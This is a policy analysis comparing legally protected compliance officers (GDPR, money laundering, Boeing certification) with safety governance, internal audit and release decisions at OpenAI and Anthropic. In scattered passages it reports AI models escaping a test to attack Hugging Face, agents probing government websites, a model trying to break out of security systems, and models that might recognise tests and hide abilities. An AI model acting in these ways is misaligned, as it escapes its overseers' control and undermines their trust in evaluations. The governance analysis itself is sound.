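Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, contains a safeguard that Braithwaite did not propose. The organisation must make sure nobody gives the officer instructions on how to do the job. It must also provide the necessary resources, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

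The company can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, a distinction that mattered in a German case. Leistritz, a private company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice, explaining that it was reorganising and would outsource both jobs. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR forbids dismissal on grounds related to the officer's tasks but does not govern the rest of the employment relationship. Under the GDPR alone, a company could therefore remove an officer in a genuine reorganisation. An officer who suspected that the reorganisation was a pretext would have to show that her dismissal was linked to her tasks as officer.

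German law protected her better, because it allowed an employer to dismiss a mandatory data protection officer only for just cause. The lower German courts had found that the reorganisation was not just cause. The European judges accepted this stricter rule, provided that a company could still remove an officer who was no longer qualified or did not do the job properly. The German statute also protected officers for a year after they left the role, so a company could not simply appoint someone else and then dismiss the former officer.

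The officer has few duties towards the regulator. Under the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, the version of the law that Britain kept after leaving the EU, the officer cooperates with the regulator, acts as its contact point and may consult it "where appropriate". The organisation must give the regulator the officer's contact details. These articles don't require the officer to report that management has rejected their advice, or the company to report a dismissal. Article 38 also binds the officer to secrecy or confidentiality, as national law prescribes, so an officer who wanted to tell the regulator about a dispute with management would have to work out whether that law allowed it.

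### Money laundering reporting officers

British law comes closest to a compliance director with a personal duty to inform the state. Financial firms must appoint a money laundering reporting officer to oversee their defences against money laundering. In *SYSC 6.3 Financial crime*, their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires the officer to have enough authority, independence, information and resources to do the job, and says the officer should report to senior management at least once a year.

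According to guidance from JMLSG (2026), the financial industry's steering group on money laundering, the regulator, the FCA, must approve each officer before they start. The officer must also be free to contact the FCA and the National Crime Agency directly. If a bank is deciding whether to go ahead with a suspicious payment, the officer can discuss it with the agency without a superior's permission.

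Employees who suspect money laundering report to the firm's "nominated officer", a role that the reporting officer can also hold. Under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the nominated officer commits a crime by failing to pass a well-founded suspicion to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable, unless there is a reasonable excuse. An officer who had reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering can be convicted even if they did not actually suspect it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, according to the Gambling Commission's *Failing to report (nominated officer)*.

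Suppose a bank's most profitable client receives a series of unexplained transfers, and a clerk reports them to the nominated officer. The chief executive may want to keep the client, but that does not change the officer's legal duty, and the officer can cite the threat of prison when refusing him.

A firm can dismiss its reporting officer, but it must tell the regulator. The officer is an approved senior manager, and FCA rules require a firm to notify the regulator as soon as practicable after it learns that it will have to report such a manager's dismissal or suspension. Where possible, it should do so within one business day. The same rule applies if the officer resigns while under investigation. A settlement with a departing officer does not release the firm from these duties.

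Protection is weaker outside the FCA's remit. *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations (2017) give a business 14 days to tell its supervisor who its nominated officer is, and 14 days to report any later appointment. The supervisor would learn of a replacement, but not necessarily the reason for it. Britain's tax authority supervises some of these businesses, and its guidance *Nominated Officer* instructs staff to confirm that the officer is senior enough to act independently.

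The duty in section 331 is strong, but it concerns other people's crimes. Reports are typically about a customer, whereas Braithwaite's director reports the company's own managers. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be an officer who had to tell the authorities about a user trying to build a weapon, but had no similar duty to report that managers had skipped a safety test.

It is also unclear how much the criminal penalty contributes. The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) that prosecutors had seldom used the parallel offence in section 330, which covers other staff in these businesses, but that new guidance might lead to more charges. Few prosecutions could mean that people obey the law or that nobody checks. An officer who faces prison for staying silent also has a reason to report doubtful cases, and those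 reports can make the useful ones harder to find.

The table applies the seven tests to the three roles. For the British officer, it describes a firm that the FCA regulates.

| Test | Digital Services Act compliance head | GDPR data protection officer | British money laundering reporting officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports to the top | Yes, to the management body | Yes, to the highest level of management | Partly: reports to senior management at least yearly |
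| 2. Protected appointment, dismissal and pay | Partly: the management body must approve removal | Partly: no dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Partly: the FCA approves the appointment, but the firm can dismiss |
| 3. Separate budget | No, but the company must provide sufficient resources | No, but the company must provide necessary resources | No, but the firm must provide sufficient resources |
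| 4. Written overruling from the top | No | No, though nobody may instruct the officer | No, but a nominated officer's duty to report overrides management's wishes |
| 5. Regulator hears of a dismissal | No | No | Yes, normally within one business day |
| 6. Criminal duty to report refusals | No | No | No, but a nominated officer must report suspected money laundering |
| 7. Regular signed declaration to the regulator | No | No | No |

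None of the three roles has a budget protected from management. The laws require "sufficient" or "necessary" resources and let the company decide what that means. A compliance head who asks for ten testers and receives four would have trouble proving a violation.

### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, goes further than any of these laws by letting company employees do part of its work. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme allows manufacturers such as Boeing to carry out safety checks that they would otherwise need from the FAA, as Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains. Boeing's employees act for the FAA when they do these checks, but Boeing pays them.

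Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Regulators grounded the model for 20 months.

Boeing had been under commercial pressure from the start. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had planned a completely new aircraft until American Airlines warned in 2011 that it was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. One analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion, while putting new engines on the existing 737 would cost about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines. A central aim of the programme was to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, so a safety concern that suggested pilots needed more training was unwelcome.

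The committee found that Boeing engineers had raised several of the right concerns about MCAS. In December 2015, one questioned its reliance on a single sensor. Others asked what would happen if the sensor failed or the software activated repeatedly. Boeing dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately. The engineers' emails show that people inside the company had important information that did not change the design. They do not prove that managers overruled the employees acting for the FAA, because the committee identifies the senders only as Boeing engineers.

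In a February 2021 report, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the delegated unit's structure did not ensure that its members were "adequately independent". The FAA had taken steps to address concerns about undue pressure on them, but the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify serious risks in future.

Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing struggled to combine oversight with certification work. The FAA also did not fully understand MCAS, as Shepardson (2021) reported in *U.S. audit report cites 'weaknesses' in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*. An agency that delegates inspection still needs people who can tell when the company's inspectors have missed something, and Braithwaite's scheme depends on this too.

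Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each new member of these units and makes it illegal for supervisors at companies that build large airliners to interfere with the members' work. Two months after the Act passed, the inspector general issued a report with 14 further recommendations. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the report's conclusion that "much work remains".

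Boeing also reorganised the unit. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against members through their salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. The second test is meant to detect this weakness. A manager who helps set an inspector's pay still has influence over the inspector, even when interference is banned.

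Members of Boeing's unit could also approve parts of the design on the government's behalf, a power that Braithwaite did not give to compliance units. A regulator may still catch a violation in a later review if a compliance unit misses it, but when a delegated unit wrongly approves a design, the company already has the official approval it needs. Any plan to let AI developers' own staff certify models for a government would carry this additional risk.

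### Compliance programmes on paper and in practice

The Boeing case is a single disaster, and people study disasters because something went wrong. For a broader view, Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of the 2,500 largest businesses in Australia. They asked how fully each had implemented a system for complying with competition and consumer law, such as the rules against price-fixing and misleading advertisements. They also drew on 100 earlier interviews with regulators, lawyers, compliance advisers and business people who had faced enforcement.

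The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission had encouraged compliance systems since 1991 because it could not investigate most complaints. In the 2003–2004 financial year, it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court, or about one in 2,400. It could not fine anyone itself, but it persuaded courts to consider a company's compliance system when they set a penalty, and a company without a working system could expect to pay more.

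Parker and Nielsen concluded that most companies' efforts were "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Systems for handling customer complaints were common, but companies had less fully adopted other elements, including training, management accountability, whistleblowing, performance measurement and discipline. A complaints desk is useful to a business even if no regulator asks for one, but disciplining a successful sales manager is harder. Braithwaite had likewise expected companies to neglect measures that required some sacrifice.

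The survey is limited evidence about independent units. It relied on companies' own accounts of which systems they had, which may be exaggerated, and it did not measure how often they broke the law. Most of the companies were not legally required to have a compliance unit, let alone one whose head had to report to a regulator, so the results describe what happens when the state mainly encourages compliance systems and rewards companies for having them.

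The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec had already attacked such rewards on legal and theoretical grounds in a 2003 article on what she called "cosmetic compliance". In Parker and Nielsen's summary of this line of criticism, companies do only enough to look legitimate, and courts and regulators lack the skills and resources to tell a serious programme from box-ticking. If a company can reduce its fine just by producing a manual and a training course, the law makes misconduct cheaper.

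The same danger applies to the seven tests. An AI company could appoint a compliance director who reports to the board and has a fixed budget, but choose someone who never objects. The company would pass the first three tests without becoming any safer.

In a 2002 case that Parker and Nielsen cite, an Australian judge criticised the lender Wizard Mortgage for describing its compliance programme in generalities and producing no internal documents about it. Braithwaite wanted regulators to look for similar evidence. Under his scheme, an agency auditing a compliance unit would count the offenders each company had disciplined and compare how often it had dismissed, demoted or fined them. At an AI company, an auditor could ask how many releases the unit had delayed in the past year and what happened to the staff who delayed them. The auditor would have reason to look more closely if the unit had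 recorded no disagreements over dozens of releases.

Parker and Nielsen found that companies put better compliance systems in place after the Australian regulator took enforcement action, and they did not advise the regulator to give up on such systems. Internal units and outside enforcement therefore seem to work better together than apart, which is a problem for any government that hopes to rely on internal units because it cannot afford enforcement.

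## Safety teams and oversight bodies inside AI companies

AI developers employ many people to study the dangers of their models, but few of those people can stop a release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive or other senior managers make most of these decisions, and directors or outside trustees can intervene in some cases. Neither company's published framework requires anyone to tell a regulator when management rejects safety advice.

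### OpenAI

OpenAI works under two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is its own system for handling the most severe risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, applies parts of that system to meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026).

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends how much protection a model needs. Its members are safety leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI, they can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

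Suppose the group finds that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and asks for another month to work on the safeguards. Leadership could decide that the existing safeguards are good enough and release the model. The committee could object if someone told it about the disagreement in time.

The committee, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases, has more power than the advisory group. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the company agreed that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Its members don't test models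 themselves, so they depend on staff and managers to report problems to them.

OpenAI also has a chief compliance officer. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company promises regular legal and compliance reviews to check that its risk management staff follow the framework. These reviews are the nearest thing to a compliance unit in its published rules. The only specific power the document gives the compliance officer is to propose changes to the framework, which the advisory group and several other managers can also do. The legal department runs the process, and important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say that the committee has to approve them.

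### Anthropic

Anthropic's main safety official is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer implements the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts, oversees the resources for this work and interprets unclear rules. The officer also receives reports that colleagues have broken the policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

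Braithwaite would have had different people approve releases and investigate reports about them. If an employee reported that Anthropic had released a model without a promised safeguard, the officer might have to investigate a release they had approved. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

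Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The company follows four steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. Outside experts usually comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.
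4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trust is a group of outside trustees who can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The internal criticism shows them what the staff disputed as well as what the two decision-makers concluded, but they normally receive it after the decision.

The board and the trust must both approve a report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. For example, if a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers but a rival already sold an equally capable one, managers would need both approvals to go ahead mainly because of the rival's model. If they argued instead that their own safeguards made the model safe enough, they would only have to notify the board and the trust.

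Anthropic's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and no rule on who can dismiss the officer. The officer has to approve releases, so a refusal should work as a veto. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi lists the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust among those who can veto big advances. He still concludes that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

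Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before its own staff start using them, when outsiders know least. It also includes a review by Claude of one of its risk assessments. Claude may find mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The new version makes these commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay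 if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker, but it has not promised to stop if a rival continues with poor safeguards.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Kaplan also cited competitive pressure in an interview with *Time*. A critic in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the old policy as conditional on what other companies did.

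The change would make a compliance director's job harder. Under the old rule, the director could ask whether the required safeguards were in place. The director would now also have to judge how close competitors are and how good their safeguards are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Management could nearly always defend its decision as a reasonable judgement.

Other revisions changed who sees the evidence. According to Anthropic's online change log (2026), the trust gained regular briefings in April, along with the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had promised to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees because it wanted to restrict highly sensitive information as the company grew. The remaining staff see a version with a few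 redactions, so fewer people can notice errors in the sensitive passages.

The same log contains an older example of a company changing a rule it had broken. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. Anthropic may well have been right, but it set the new deadline itself, whereas under enforced self-regulation a regulator would have had to agree.

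Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 described similar arrangements in less detail. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left plans for dealing with a dangerous model to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. It also said that Google aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not brought under control. This aim came closer to Braithwaite's duty than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's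 rules, but it was not an obligation. It also depended on the company's own assessment of the model, so an overruled safety officer could not have triggered it.

At Meta, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk with help from other specialists. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more tests or required further safeguards. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, planned to name "risk owners" who would each be responsible for reducing a particular risk, which would make them managers rather than compliance officers.

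### The independence tests applied

The table compares the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic on the main points of the independence checklist. "Not public" means the company's framework sets no rule on that point.

| Test | OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Members are company staff; protection from dismissal not public | Members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Not public | Trustees choose their successors |
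| Reporting line | Advises OpenAI's leadership | Foundation board | Not public; decides jointly with the chief executive | Outside management |
| Budget | Not public | Not public | Oversees resources for the policy; no protected budget | Not public |
| Pay | Not public | Not public | Not public | Trustees hold no direct stake in Anthropic |
| Power to block | No, leadership can reject its advice | Yes, can halt a release | Must approve releases, but no rule for a dispute with the chief executive | Only over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals |
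| Duty to tell a regulator when overruled | No | No | No | No |

The most independent bodies are the furthest from the work. Members of OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs, but they would not see an unfinished test in a model's release file unless someone showed it to them. The advisory group and the Responsible Scaling Officer are close enough to see it but have less protection.

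### Research staff and compliance staff

Most safety teams do research or build parts of the product. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that staff trained Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills, to refuse harmful requests, built monitors to catch dangerous behaviour and tested the results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. In another test, the earlier model tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

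Safety researchers succeed when a model becomes safe enough to release, while a compliance officer's job is to make sure the company keeps its promises, even if that delays the release. She might know much less about hacking than the researchers, but she would be judging safeguards that other people built.

When a company reorganises, managers can move safety researchers to other projects without breaking any rule. If the law required a compliance unit, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms, the company would have to maintain that function even if its staff moved or left.

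### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since 2024. It created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. A protected budget would have given the team an enforceable claim to that computing power.

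In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Members of both teams moved to other parts of the company. Neither team decided whether models were safe to release, so disbanding them is weaker evidence about OpenAI's control of its releases than disbanding a team with that responsibility would be.

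The reported end of the Preparedness team is more serious, but disputed. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* reports that OpenAI told Constantin (2026) it had not disbanded the team, and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

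Both accounts agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks. Constantin argues that no single team sees all the risks any more, although Jain presumably does if all three leaders report to her. A model's risks can span more than one team's area. For example, an AI agent might break into a laboratory's network and then use the data there to help design a pathogen. The cyber team might judge the break-in manageable, and the biology team might assume that the agent could not get the data.

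The reorganisation also left a question about OpenAI's legal framework, which in May listed a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems among the people who could propose changes to it. In the reply that Constantin printed in August, OpenAI mentioned Jain and the three research leaders but no Head of Preparedness. A British bank must promptly tell its regulator if it dismisses its money laundering reporting officer, but the public learned about the changes at OpenAI from a newspaper more than two weeks after they happened.

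### Pay in equity

Safety staff at AI companies usually own equity in the company whose releases they might delay. This equity may be a large part of their pay, since Ganz and Koch cite a figure of roughly half for engineers at Anthropic. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework requires safety officials to be paid differently.

Imagine a safety manager with $2 million in company shares and a salary of $300,000. She believes that delaying a model would cut the company's value by 5 percent, which would cost her $100,000, or a third of her salary. She also believes there is a 1 percent chance that releasing the model now would cause a disaster and make her shares worthless. Her expected loss from the disaster is

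0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000.

Financially, she is $80,000 better off if the release goes ahead, even though the disaster might kill people. Her shares give her some reason to be careful, because if she thought the chance of disaster was above 5 percent, she would be better off financially without the release. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares, so her financial interest in preventing it is far too small.

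Companies can also use equity to keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported on it. Anthropic promises in its current policy not to use such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

A company could pay its compliance staff in cash, or in shares that they could sell only years later, when any harm from a release would be easier to see. Compliance officers paid in cash would lose no money if a release were delayed, but the company might struggle to recruit people who could earn much more in its other departments. A stock market listing makes the problem of how to pay them more pressing, because staff can then sell shares whose price changes daily. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI described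 its July reorganisation as streamlining before a listing.

### What OpenAI's board knew in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had full formal authority to oversee the company, which it controlled through a non-profit organisation. Its members had no duty to make money for investors.

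The directors had trouble finding out what was happening in the company. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Much of the directors' evidence came from executives who bypassed him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

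The board gave in within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Many were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

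A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The crisis is better evidence of how hard it was for the board to get information. A compliance director with a duty to report to the board could have told it about any gaps in the safety processes, without secret memos. The crisis also showed that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him.

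### The training pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some work for safety reasons at considerable cost. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it shut down some research uses of its models while it tightened security. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, of the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

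OpenAI's two main accounts of the pause, *Path to Astra* and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), do not identify who made the decision. Altman announced the pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group would recommend a pause and leadership would decide, so Altman or someone acting for him probably made the final decision. The public does not know whether the advisory group asked for the pause, whether anyone opposed it or whether the board's committee had a say in restarting the training.

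The framework had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A safety researcher who wanted more time could point to a written rule. But OpenAI links the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face attack, and the two employees' earlier emails about weak security had not stopped the work.

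OpenAI also gave its staff a new power to stop activity in immediate emergencies. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds that a model has probably broken out of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI has not said whether an executive can overrule them.

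The pause was expensive for OpenAI, and the extra monitoring took about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. The company's operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. These choices are evidence that its leaders will give up something for safety, at least after a public failure.

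刘 quotes some online commenters who were more suspicious and wondered whether the pause was marketing or a respectable excuse for stopping a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not tell, since OpenAI decided both when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. A signed statement from a compliance director would have helped settle the question.

### The delayed release that autumn

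OpenAI stopped again in late September, when it paused training of its latest models within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company again set its own condition for resuming and would itself decide when that condition was met.

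OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said publicly that this was because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, as KPRC AM 950's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported. Her role suggests that the head of safety had real influence over the release, but it does not prove that she could have blocked it if Altman had wanted to go ahead. Testing that would require a case in which the two disagreed, and companies have little reason to publicise such disagreements.

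On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and a company with that freedom can usually also decide when to resume.

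### The case for keeping safety staff in product decisions

AI companies have good reasons to keep their safety staff close to the people who build the models. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can see what happens inside it. An inspector who arrives just before release can do little about either. At OpenAI, for example, safety staff changed how Astra learned, and the company's monitors run during training as well as after release.

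Close involvement also produces better tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of hacking ability, but OpenAI's staff worried that the model had already seen the test material in training. They built a new test from 20 more recent security flaws, and Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. A compliance officer working from a checklist might have simply recorded the perfect score. Anthropic makes a related argument against rigid rules. It found that a strict three-month schedule led its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

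These are strong arguments for having safety researchers in the product teams, but they do not rule out a separate compliance unit. The drug companies that Braithwaite studied had scientists who developed the products and quality control staff who could reject a batch. An AI company could likewise let its researchers design the tests and have a few compliance officers check that the tests were run. The officers would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a useless test, and they would sometimes hold up a release for a poor reason. Managers are more likely to mind these delays than the salaries of ten officers, which would be a small expense at a company with thousands of employees.

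## Internal audit and outside compliance reviews for AI developers

Most listed companies use the three lines model to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line is the managers who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who help the managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check both groups for the board and take no part in their work.

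Suppose an AI developer is preparing a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The head of research is responsible for that risk. Her team trains the model to refuse dangerous questions, adds a filter and reports that testers got past it twice in 500 attempts. The chief risk officer's staff challenge the figure because the team has retrained the model since the test. They ask for a new test, and the testers get through 15 times. The researchers repair the filter, and the chief risk officer tells the board that the risk is now acceptable.

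Some months later, the internal auditors pull the records of the last six releases instead of repeating the test. They find that four of the models were retrained late, but that the risk staff asked for a new test for only two of them. They tell the board's audit committee that the chief risk officer's assurances are less reliable than they look.

Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* why a board needs reports from both the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that assessment. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

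Braithwaite's compliance unit would belong with the specialists because it tells managers what to correct as they work. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, publishes standards that treat a bank's risk management, compliance and internal audit as independent of management.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers need auditors because their safety tests can give misleading results. The people who test a model during training often built it and want to release it. They may never test for some dangerous ability, or assume that a laboratory result will hold in the real world. A model might even recognise a test and hide what it can do. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and check whether early results predict later ones.

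Internal auditors would also check whether the company follows its safety framework. A framework may require a costly pause when safeguards are inadequate, which gives everyone involved a reason to find them adequate. Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether the company takes its commitments seriously or only meets them formally. He cites the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 as a warning about directors who lack information, but says it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed the outcome.

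Schuett also suggests that auditors serve as a contact for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who are independent of management and could take the case to the board. They could also advise whistleblowers on how to protect themselves. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could show them material that would be dangerous to publish. Schuett admits that this is not a typical job for internal auditors. The channel would also still be internal, so if the directors sided with the research lead, the engineer would be no safer and more people would know who had complained.

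Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in good auditors. Schuett expects audits to slow AI companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and might have added weeks or months to the process. Senior managers can also use informal influence to compromise auditors' independence. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI, or AI specialists in auditing. Schuett does not trust developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily and thinks regulators may eventually have to require it.

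### Four choices in setting up the function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the decisions a developer would face, starting with what the auditors should examine. The table shows the paper's comparison.

| Subject of the audit | What auditors check | Cost and delay | How fast findings go out of date | What they can miss |
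|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Dangerous abilities, refusals, filters | High | Fast, as people find new ways round safeguards | Theft of the model |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | More slowly | How often the model's safeguards fail |
| Governance | Who approves releases, who can override safeguards, what the board sees | Low | Slowest | Whether the technical safeguards work |

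Outside experts already test individual models, so audits of systems and governance would fill a larger gap. Governance audits are cheap but can give false assurance. For example, in 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but intruders exploited known software flaws that it had not patched.

The next choice is how much the auditors may see. Sharing organisation charts and policies carries little security risk, but these documents show only what the company intends. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow the policies. To find out whether the safeguards work, auditors need test results, system logs and sometimes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A leak of the weights could be catastrophic, so Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitoring auditors' sessions. OpenAI set similar limits when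 it let Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models to look for scheming. If a company refuses technical access altogether, its auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

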